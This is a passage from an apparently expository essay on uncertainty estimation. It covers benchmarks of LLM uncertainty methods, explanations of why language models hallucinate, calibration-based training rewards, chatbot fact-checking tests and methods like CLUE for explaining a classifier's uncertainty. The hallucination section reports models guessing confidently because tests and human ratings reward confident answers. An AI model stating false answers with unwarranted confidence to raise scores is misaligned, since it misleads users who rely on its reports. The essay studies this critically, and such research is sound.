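| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density did best on questions with one right answer. It combines the probabilities of sampled replies with their similarity in meaning. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled replies by meaning, was only slightly better than the probability of the reply itself, which can be computed without extra samples. This grouping seems to add little for short factual answers.

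All 16 methods did worse when questions had several right answers. Suppose a doctor asks for one symptom of lung cancer, and the model divides its probability evenly among eight correct symptoms. The entropy is 3 bits, although any of the eight answers would be right. Semantic entropy is also 3 bits, because the eight symptoms differ in meaning.

When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently. The uncertainty estimates for these answers were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

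The averages for verbalised confidence hide large differences between models. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, while the two smallest models scored about 0.43. On questions with several right answers, the method remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but failed badly for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Goloburda and colleagues left out models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the ranking may not hold for them.

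*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why the methods work on unambiguous questions and fail on ambiguous ones. If only one answer is right, a perfect model puts all its probability on that answer, so any spread shows that the model is imperfect. If two answers are equally good, a perfect model may split its probability evenly between them, but so may a model that is guessing. The entropy is 1 bit either way, as it was for patients A and B. Goloburda and colleagues report that methods could drop to nearly random performance in Tomov and colleagues' tests. In Goloburda and colleagues' own tests, performance on questions with several right answers fell less, by 27% for semantic entropy and 57% for verbalised confidence.

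### Different tasks and settings

The task also affects which method works best. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, with five models that either answered directly or reasoned first. The results depended on both the task and whether the model reasoned first, but Deg and EigV performed best overall. In the table above, by contrast, Deg is one of the weaker methods and EigV performs about as well as the plain probability of the reply.

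Different questions and models may account for much of this disagreement, and grading can matter too. Liang and colleagues note that some papers count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, while others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the results as if they were equivalent. If the reference is "lung cancer", exact matching marks "pulmonary carcinoma" as wrong, and a method scores worse for giving that answer low uncertainty.

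Ou and colleagues also found lower uncertainty estimates in larger models. They call this an empirical scaling law, which is a strong term for a pattern in a handful of models. Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the error rate falls too. The hospital would learn more by testing a few methods on its doctors' questions with the model it plans to use.

### An error in every sample

If all ten replies mean that the growth is benign, the semantic entropy is zero even if they are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones change from sample to sample, and the rest are always the same. Withholding the 20 unstable answers leaves 80, of which ten are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 20% to 12.5%, but disagreement between samples can't help reduce it further because the remaining answers never change.

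*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure only how consistent a model's answers are, and so can create a false sense of safety. This is right about errors that a model repeats consistently. But the paper overstates the problem when it calls these methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality", because consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. If they were not, semantic entropy could not have scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer.

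Rewording the question can expose some errors that a model repeats from sample to sample. Herbold and Lemmerich treat the wording of the prompt as a separate source of uncertainty, which ten samples from a single prompt don't measure. A model that calls the growth benign ten times in a row may call it cancer when the doctor rephrases her question. If it calls the growth benign however she asks, she still needs evidence from outside the model, such as a biopsy.

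### Why language models guess

Language models often give an answer instead of expressing doubt, even when their sampled answers disagree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The semantic entropy of those answers is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples, so comparing them clearly showed uncertainty that the individual answers didn't express.

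Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They argue that a model will produce falsehoods even if the text contains none, because producing only true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones. They express this as a bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of true statements and |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The misclassification rate comes from an imagined test made up half of true statements and half of random plausible falsehoods. The test counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, meaning the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text.

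For a perfectly calibrated model, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some falsehoods may lie above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they have a probability at least as large as their share of all falsehoods.
2. Some true statements may lie below the threshold. Because the model is calibrated, the total probability below the threshold is the same as in the training text, where it belongs entirely to true statements. But in the model, the true statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E|, so falsehoods must make up the rest.
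3. The misclassification rate is half the share of falsehoods above the threshold plus half the share of true statements below it. Doubling this rate and subtracting |V|/|E| gives the bound.

Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the misclassification rate is 10% and δ is 0.01, at least 18.7% of the birthdays the model produces are wrong.

Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), connects this to a classic statistical method that uses the share of facts appearing only once in a sample to estimate how many facts the sample has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

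The rest of the explanation is how people test models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One replies "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of the 30 right and scores 76, but also gives 24 false answers. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when an answer had more than a 75% chance of being right, and the guessing model would score 4. Kalai and colleagues want this kind of change in the main existing tests, because they think adding a few separate tests for hallucination won't be enough.

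Their premise about scoring is largely correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which both consist of difficult expert questions. SWE-bench and IFEval, also on the list, are weaker examples because they test software repair and instruction following, where "I don't know" is seldom a useful response. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but separately from accuracy.

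There is less evidence that test scores make models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing comes from developers' efforts to raise them. Training on human ratings is another possible cause, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that such training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they could discourage guessing without waiting for the tests to change. Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI, which could do this.

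The bound also does not mean that a finished chatbot must produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it imitates the training text poorly. The "must" in the title of the 2023 paper therefore applies to models that imitate their training text well, and further training can make a model imitate it less closely. But giving credit for "I don't know" helps only when something in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would do little about a misconception that appears in every sample.

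### Training with calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests the effect of changing the reward and finds that training with the usual one makes calibration worse. Compared with test scores, this is more direct evidence that rewarding only correctness leads to overconfidence.

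The paper's method, RLCR, requires the model to state a numerical confidence c after its reasoning, and adds a Brier penalty to the reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, the penalty in principle gives the model no reason to choose an answer that is less likely to be right. But a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average, so the model earns more by guessing with low confidence than by not answering.

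*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration while accuracy remained strong, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. RLCR also did better than classifiers trained afterwards to assign confidence scores. However, computing the reward requires marking each answer right or wrong against a correct answer, which is much harder for a free-text description of a scan than for a mathematics problem.

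*RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends the idea to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. A model might reason that a shadow "could be either" and then report 95% confidence that it is benign. Training that uses both statements can detect such a mismatch.

### Confident answers from current chatbots

Chatbots in public use still give wrong answers with little sign of doubt. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, found that even leading models do so at significant rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

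The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and others changed from one day to the next.

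The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story about the findings. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others. Gemini once gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

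Repeated sampling might catch the football error if the answers also vary within a single day. It would be less useful for an outdated fact that a model gives every time, which needs to be checked against a current source. Twenty-two questions about British public life are not enough to establish how well calibrated these chatbots are in general. Full Fact also judged whether answers communicated uncertainty, rather than collecting confidence scores to compare with accuracy.

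Some of the failures came from questions that were less specific than they looked. Rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several chatbots gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. Goloburda and colleagues similarly found that models given unclear questions chose one interpretation and answered it. Adding a percentage, as in "You need photo ID, 60% confidence", would not help the user much. It would be more useful to ask where she lives and which election she means.

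### Asking the user

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci propose building agents that ask such questions, in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment*. They argue that a single score, or a pair of scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, suits tasks with fixed inputs and outputs but not conversations. A user may leave out information, or may not have decided exactly what she wants. They suggest three directions for research:

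- Agents should detect underspecification, meaning missing information or an unclear task.
- They should reduce it by asking follow-up questions.
- When doubt remains, they should explain in words where it comes from, which answers are possible and what further information would help.

Suppose a patient asks whether she needs another scan, and that she needs one if the growth is new but not if it has stayed the same size for two years. If the two cases are equally likely, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, and asking her about earlier scans removes all of it. Before the agent asks, this uncertainty looks aleatoric because nothing in her message settles the answer. It becomes reducible once the agent can ask, much as patient A's did once the hospital added a blood test. Kirchhof and colleagues use such changes to argue that the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty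 doesn't hold in conversation.

The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested almost never asked for clarification on their own, so developers would have to train or instruct them to ask. Developers would also have to decide when a question is worth the user's time, because an agent that asks about every request would be tiresome. To decide this, they would need to estimate how much the clarification would change the answer, which again requires measuring uncertainty.

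Like stated percentages, explanations in words can be wrong. An agent might attribute its uncertainty to a blurred scan when the actual cause is that its training data contained few tumours of that kind. The doctor would then order a sharper scan, which wouldn't help. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numerical estimates remain useful for some purposes. For instance, a hospital that sorts a day's scans by uncertainty needs a number for each scan, even if the agent can explain its uncertainty well.

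## Explaining which inputs make a model uncertain

Knowing that the network is unsure about a scan doesn't tell a doctor what to do next. If she also knew which part of the scan caused the uncertainty, she could look there first or order an image that shows it better. Developers could use the same information to find kinds of scans that are missing from the training set.

Most explanation methods show why a network gave a particular answer, not why it was uncertain. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses it to estimate how much each part of the input counts towards a diagnosis. SHAP divides the prediction among the parts of the input by a rule from game theory. For a scan with a cancer probability of 0.97, either method might highlight the ragged edge of a growth. For a scan with a probability of 0.50, they would mark some regions as evidence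 for cancer and others as evidence against it. But the network may be uncertain because of something the scan lacks, such as a clear view of a growth half hidden by a rib.

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced a method for explaining a network's uncertainty. They point out that LIME and SHAP can only attribute a prediction to what the input already contains. Both methods also require the user to choose which answer to explain, which is awkward when several are about equally likely. An uncertain prediction may also depend on chance details of training, such as the starting weights, as much as on the input. They therefore recommend explaining the answer when the network is certain and explaining the uncertainty when it isn't.

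### Why following the gradient can mislead

The only earlier method that Antorán and colleagues knew of was uncertainty sensitivity analysis, which Depeweg and others proposed in 2017. It scores each input by how strongly the uncertainty responds to a small change in it, averaged over N test cases:

Iᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ |∂H(yₙ | xₙ) / ∂xₙ,ᵢ|

Here H is the uncertainty, such as the entropy, and xₙ,ᵢ is the value of input i for case n. To explain a single case, one can move its inputs a step against that case's own gradient of H, since this direction lowers the uncertainty fastest, and see which inputs changed.

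The toy network from the first section, with a logit of 2x, shows two weaknesses of this approach. At x = 0.5 the probability of cancer is 0.73, and the gradient correctly shows that a larger x would lower the entropy. But a large enough step ends at x = 10, where the network is almost certain even though the training set had no scans there. At x = 0 the probability is 0.5 and the network is least certain, but the method would give x an importance of zero because the slope of the entropy is zero at its peak.

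The first weakness is much worse for images. A scan may have a million pixels, and changing each one slightly in the right direction can make a network certain without making the scan any clearer to a person. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Antorán and colleagues changed an ambiguous handwritten digit this way, in a single step. The result had low entropy but looked like the same digit covered in noise, and some of the changed pixels are always black in real digits. When they averaged the sensitivities over the whole test set, the result looked like white noise, and a picture like that would show a doctor which pixel changes could fool the network but not why it was unsure.

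### A latent space of plausible inputs

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanation) avoids this by searching only among plausible inputs. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model's output to change. Here the output is the uncertainty, so the explanation is a plausible scan, similar to the original, that the network is certain about.

CLUE finds plausible versions using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each scan into a small cloud of possible latent codes, each a short list of numbers, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the scan from a code in that cloud. Training also pulls the clouds towards a common bell curve. As a result, nearby codes usually decode to similar scans. The set of all possible codes is called the latent space.

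Antorán and colleagues compressed images of 784 pixels into 20 numbers, and table rows into four to eight. Moving through such a small space might make a digit more slanted or close a gap in its outline, but it can't easily add arbitrary noise, because the decoder has learned to produce only things that resemble its training data. The restriction isn't perfect, and in one test codes from the gaps between clusters of digits decoded to malformed images. But these images also made the classifier uncertain, so a search for certainty will tend to avoid them.

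### How CLUE works

Let x₀ be the original scan and x(z) the scan that the decoder produces from the code z. CLUE looks for the code that minimises

L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + λ ‖x(z) − x₀‖₁

The first term is the network's uncertainty about the decoded scan. The second is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, multiplied by a weight λ. Using absolute changes favours explanations that alter a few things and leave the rest alone. The search goes like this:

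1. Encode the original scan to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code into a scan.
3. Run the classifier on this scan and compute its uncertainty.
4. Add the distance from the original.
5. Use the gradient of the total to adjust the code, and return to step 2.
6. Stop when the total no longer falls much, or after 35 rounds, and decode the final code.

The classifier and the VAE stay fixed throughout, and only the code changes.

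Suppose the original scan has an entropy of 1 bit and λ is 0.01. A version with a sharper edge to the growth has an entropy of 0.2 and pixel changes that add up to 40, so its total is 0.2 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.6. A textbook picture of cancer has an entropy of 0.05, but its changes add up to 120, so its total is 0.05 + 0.01 × 120 = 1.25. CLUE selects the version with the sharper edge because its total is lower. With a small enough λ, it would select the textbook picture, so the explanation depends partly on a setting that the developer chooses. Antorán and colleagues set λ for each dataset so that the two terms had similar sizes.

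The full objective can also include a penalty for changing the prediction. Antorán and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, so the predicted diagnosis for a CLUE may differ from the one for the original scan. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a scan halfway between two diagnoses can be changed to fit either one clearly. But a CLUE only shows what would make the network certain, and the network could still be wrong.

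CLUE works with any measure of uncertainty that has a gradient. Developers could use only the epistemic part to look for gaps in the training data. Antorán and colleagues mostly applied CLUE to Bayesian neural networks, but found that it also works on ordinary networks, where it can explain only the uncertainty that comes from noise in the data.

The user sees the difference between the original input and the CLUE. For images, each pixel's change is squared but keeps its sign, so a change of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01. This hides the small errors the VAE makes in rebuilding any image. Two colours distinguish what would have to be added to the image from what would have to be removed to make the network more certain. For tables, CLUE highlights every changed category and every quantity that has moved by at least 15 percentile points relative to the training data.

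### Several explanations for one person

COMPAS is a dataset of American defendants that researchers use to predict who will be arrested or charged again. Antorán and colleagues used a version with seven inputs. One uncertain case was a woman over 45 on a felony charge with one prior conviction. Starting the search from slightly different codes produced several CLUEs, of which three brought the uncertainty below the threshold:

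| | Original | First CLUE | Second CLUE | Third CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Over 45 | Over 45 | 25–45 | 25–45 |
| Sex | Female | Female | Male | Male |
| Current charge | Felony | Misdemeanour | Misdemeanour | Felony |
| Prior convictions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Her race, earlier reoffending and days in jail stayed the same in all three. A fourth attempt changed her age and race but did not reduce the network's uncertainty enough.

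The first and third CLUEs have no change in common. Someone who saw only the first would think that her criminal record caused the uncertainty, and someone who saw only the third would blame her age and sex. More accurately, the combination of her record with her age and sex is unusual or ambiguous for the network, and changing either part resolves the uncertainty. CLUE makes no causal assumptions, so none of the CLUEs shows what would happen to a real person whose circumstances changed. The CLUEs are more useful to a developer, who might check how many older women with felony charges are in the training data.

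The example also conflicts with another statement in the paper. Antorán and colleagues write that predictions on this dataset depend only on age and prior convictions, and that CLUEs don't change either one. But all three successful CLUEs change at least one of them.

### Testing explanations against a simulated truth

An explanation should identify what makes a case hard, rather than a change that happens to reassure one network. Checking this requires knowing how uncertain each input really is, which nobody knows for real data. Antorán and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they did know:

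1. Train a generative model on a real dataset to produce inputs together with their labels, and treat it as the truth.
2. Draw artificial data from it, and use them to train the classifier and CLUE's VAE.
3. Draw more cases, pick out those the classifier is unsure about, and generate explanations for them.
4. Look up in the generative model how uncertain the label really is, before and after the change.

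A change to an input can lower the classifier's uncertainty estimate without lowering the true uncertainty. The test can detect this for aleatoric uncertainty, which has a true value in the artificial world. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the classifier and has no true value there, so the test measures how much the classifier's error falls instead.

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two other methods, the single step against the gradient and U-FIDO, which they adapted from a method for explaining predictions. U-FIDO chooses some inputs to replace with the values expected given the others, and leaves the rest unchanged.

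The score combines how much uncertainty an explanation removes with how much it changes the input. The best score is zero, and an explanation that changed nothing would score 0.71, which is a useful baseline. The table shows the scores for epistemic and then aleatoric uncertainty, with the number of inputs in brackets.

| Dataset | Sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school performance (4) | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
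| COMPAS (7) | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.02 |
| Credit default (23) | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.50 |

CLUE clearly performs best on the digits. Across all ten comparisons, CLUE and U-FIDO each come first in four, including both comparisons on the smallest tabular dataset for U-FIDO. Sensitivity analysis comes first in one, and in the remaining one, epistemic uncertainty in COMPAS, no method does better than leaving the inputs unchanged. Antorán and colleagues suggest that U-FIDO's results become more erratic as the number of inputs grows, while CLUE searches a small latent space regardless of input size.

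They repeated the comparison with a penalty for how implausible the changed input was, instead of how far it had moved. They claim that CLUE performed best in eight of the ten tasks, but their table shows six outright wins and one three-way tie, again on COMPAS, where all the methods scored 0.707. U-FIDO won the other three. Even so, CLUE's advantage is larger than it was with the first penalty, and it now wins both comparisons on the credit data.

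The artificial data came from a relative of the VAE, so the test might favour methods that use such models. Antorán and colleagues reply that CLUE and U-FIDO would both benefit. They also measured, on real data, how much of the classifier's own uncertainty each method removed and how far the result lay from the nearest training example. On digits, CLUE removed the most uncertainty and stayed closest to the training data. But on the credit data, the gradient step removed more uncertainty on average than CLUE (0.224 against 0.147) and ended up closer to the training data, though CLUE had the better average ratio of uncertainty removed to distance.

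### What the autoencoder can't draw

CLUE depends on the VAE being able to reproduce unusual inputs. When Antorán and colleagues used a VAE with too little capacity, encoding and decoding an ambiguous digit removed much of the uncertainty, because the VAE smoothed away the odd strokes that had caused it. The explanations then highlighted whatever the VAE had failed to reproduce, whether or not it mattered to the classifier. Larger VAEs preserved more of the uncertainty and led to smaller changes to the input.

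This matters for rare diseases. If the VAE's training data lacked a certain kind of tumour, the VAE may redraw it as a common one, and the highlighted region will then reflect that gap in training. For an input as foreign as a knee scan, CLUE is supposed to return the nearest familiar equivalent, some sort of chest scan. A developer can check for the problem by measuring the classifier's uncertainty after the first encoding and decoding, before the search begins. If most of the uncertainty has already gone, the explanation is suspect. The VAE doesn't need diagnoses, so a hospital can at least train it on all its scans, including unlabelled ones.

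### The user study

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether people learn anything from CLUEs. In each question, a participant saw one case that the classifier was uncertain about and a similar one that it was certain about, then predicted whether the classifier would be certain about a third case. The uncertain case and the third case were the same for everyone, but the certain case came from CLUE, a gradient step, a random draw, or a person who had searched a pool of real cases for a good match.

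Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version. They answered 18 questions, half about law-school performance and half about COMPAS. The right-hand columns of the table split the results by whether the classifier was certain about the third case.

| Source of the certain example | All questions | Third case certain | Third case uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
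| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

These percentages imply that the classifier was certain about the third case in ten of the 18 questions, so someone who always answered "certain" would have scored 56%. The students who saw gradient steps scored slightly lower.

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage comes from cases where the classifier was certain. Participants in every group recognised the uncertain cases, probably because a pilot participant had matched each third case with an uncertain example that resembled it. Participants in the other three groups mostly answered "uncertain" whether or not the classifier was. The study is therefore better evidence that CLUE helps people recognise when a classifier is certain than when it is uncertain. Part of the effect may also arise because a CLUE differs from the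 uncertain example in only a few respects, so it too tends to resemble the third case, whereas a random example usually doesn't.

Antorán and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for CLUE against each alternative, but they note that their design may produce dependent observations, which violates the assumptions of the test. They respond that the p-values are extremely low. This only partly addresses the problem, because treating 18 answers from one person as independent tends to make p-values too low. Even so, a gap of 20 percentage points between groups of ten is probably too large to be chance.

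A smaller study with digits is closer to how a developer might use CLUE. Antorán and colleagues removed sevens with a dash through the stem and fours with a closed top from the training data, so that the classifier would be uncertain about them. Five students who saw labelled examples of certain and uncertain digits predicted the classifier's certainty correctly 67% of the time. Another five who also saw CLUEs for the uncertain digits were correct 88% of the time. This suggests that people can use CLUE to find a gap in the training data, but it doesn't show that CLUE beats other explanations, because the second group had more information.

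In both studies, participants predicted what the classifier would do. They didn't decide whether to admit a student or release a defendant, and none of them worked in either field. The studies don't address whether a doctor who can predict when the network will be unsure would make fewer wrong diagnoses.

### Sets of explanations and explanations for groups

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) address the problem that one case can have many CLUEs in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*. When the search starts from random points, as in the COMPAS example, it can return the same few explanations or stray far from the original case. Their method, δ-CLUE, keeps every search within a distance δ of the original's latent code and starts from points spread throughout that region. It finds more explanations, but Ley and colleagues report that many are redundant.

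∇-CLUE therefore searches for k explanations at once and rewards them for being different:

L(z₁, …, zₖ) = (1/k) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) − λ_D D(z₁, …, zₖ)

L(zᵢ) is the ordinary CLUE objective, D measures diversity and λ_D sets its weight. One measure Ley and colleagues consider is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, where two explanations at distance d have a similarity of 1/(1 + d). For a pair of explanations the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.99 at a distance of 9. Once two explanations are clearly different, moving them further apart adds almost nothing to the determinant. Other measures count how many different answers the explanations lead to. This suits a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, but is of little use when the task has only two possible answers.

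A varied set of explanations lets a doctor pick one she can act on. For example, if one version of a scan has a sharper edge and another belongs to a younger patient, only the first gives her a reason to order another examination.

GLAM-CLUE is meant for developers who want to audit a model's behaviour on whole groups of cases. CLUE runs up to 35 rounds for every input, each of which needs the classifier's uncertainty. GLAM-CLUE instead learns one fixed shift θ in latent space for each pair of groups, such as from uncertain benign growths to certain ones:

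z_certain = z_uncertain + θ

Training chooses θ so that the shifted cases, once decoded, are close to real examples that the classifier is certain about, and it penalizes large shifts. Explaining a new case then takes one encoding, one addition and one decoding. With three diagnoses there are nine pairs of groups, so a developer could look through all nine shifts in a few minutes. However, every case in a group gets the same explanation. The training objective also doesn't include the classifier's uncertainty, so a developer should check that the classifier is certain about the shifted cases.

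### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

Instead of changing the inputs, one can ask how much each of them contributed to the uncertainty. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, do this by adapting the rule behind SHAP. The Shapley value is a way of sharing out a payoff among the members of a team:

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

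Here p is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes input j, and v(S) is the payoff when only the inputs in S are known. Each φⱼ is the change in payoff when input j becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. SHAP uses the prediction as the payoff, and Watson and colleagues use the entropy of the outcome.

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. With no other information about a patient, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An ambiguous shadow on her scan alone would raise her probability of cancer to 0.50 and the entropy to 1 bit. Her age alone would lower them to 0.05 and 0.29 bits. The shadow and her age together give a probability of 0.32 and an entropy of 0.90 bits.

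| Revealed first | Change from the shadow | Change from her age |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | +0.53 | −0.10 |
| Age | +0.61 | −0.18 |
| Average | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The two averages add up to 0.43 bits, exactly the difference between 0.47 and 0.90. The shadow causes the uncertainty, and her age reduces it slightly. CLUE would have shown what a clearer shadow looks like, but not how much each input raises or lowers the uncertainty.

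Watson and colleagues list several uses for attributing uncertainty to inputs, including detecting a change in the data and deciding which missing measurement to obtain next. The exact calculation quickly requires too much computation, since 23 inputs already have more than eight million subsets, so they offer more efficient algorithms. These attributions suit tables better than scans, because the importance of a single pixel means little to a reader.

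The result also depends on the choice of payoff. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), which builds on this approach, stresses that each payoff is used to answer a different question. For example, a developer who wants to know what the network has failed to learn needs mutual information as the payoff rather than total entropy. The earlier doubts about whether mutual information measures ignorance then also apply to the attributions.

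### Using uncertainty to explain the answer

Uncertainty estimates can also improve ordinary counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) observe that researchers have proposed many properties that such explanations should have, with a different formula for each. They argue that uncertainty and distance are enough to express the main ones. In medical diagnosis, for example, an explanation that lies where two diagnoses overlap is confusing, and its aleatoric uncertainty is high. An explanation unlike any real patient is implausible, and its epistemic uncertainty should be high.

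Sokol and colleagues built one explainer that uses only uncertainty estimates and another that also uses distance, and report that both were highly competitive with established methods on tabular data. Neither needs a VAE. But the explanations can only be as good as the estimates, which they warn depend on the type of model. In the toy network, for example, the plausible slopes all give the same prediction at x = 10, so low epistemic uncertainty would wrongly mark a scan there as a plausible explanation.

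### Explaining uncertainty in words

A language model can describe the source of its uncertainty in a sentence, which is easier to read than a difference between two images. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this in models that judge whether a claim is true. The method is also called CLUE, but it is unrelated to the latent-space method of the same name. It finds the phrases in the claim and the evidence whose agreement or conflict most affects the model's certainty, then instructs the model to explain how those phrases influenced it.

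*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on 208 participants. The experiment also forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). Each participant saw eight claims with a model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. The verdict was right for half the claims, and everyone could open two pieces of evidence. One group saw an explanation of the uncertainty, a second saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence.

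| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

Explaining the uncertainty made no statistically detectable difference to how often people used the verdict or how confident they were. Warren and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group, but it can be calculated from these figures by counting both using a right verdict and declining a wrong one as correct. By this measure, accuracy was 69.6% with explanations of uncertainty, 68.3% with explanations of the verdict and 68.7% with neither. They also tested whether the type of explanation changed how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, which amounts to testing this measure of accuracy, and found no statistically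 detectable effect (p = 0.91).

People nevertheless rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, at about 3.8 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3. Users may therefore like a method that doesn't improve their decisions. The explanations may have saved some effort, since 83% of participants who saw no explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who saw the uncertainty explained.

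The result doesn't show that explaining uncertainty is useless, because every group saw the percentage and the experiment tested only what an explanation adds to it. Participants could also check the evidence directly, which Warren and colleagues think compensated for differences between the explanations. Doctors often don't have such evidence until the biopsy results come back.

Some participants found the explanations contradictory, which may have been part of the problem. One claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as went into building it. The evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation listed the headline as a reason to think the claim false, then listed a phrase from the same headline as a reason to think it true. This explanation may accurately describe what made the model uncertain, since the phrase does match the claim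 when read without the denial. Sun's thesis distinguishes explanations that are faithful to the model from those that make sense to people and those that help them. When a model is uncertain because of something no person would find confusing, a faithful explanation will sound like nonsense, and readers can learn from it at most that the model misread the evidence.

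## The case for uncertainty as a form of transparency

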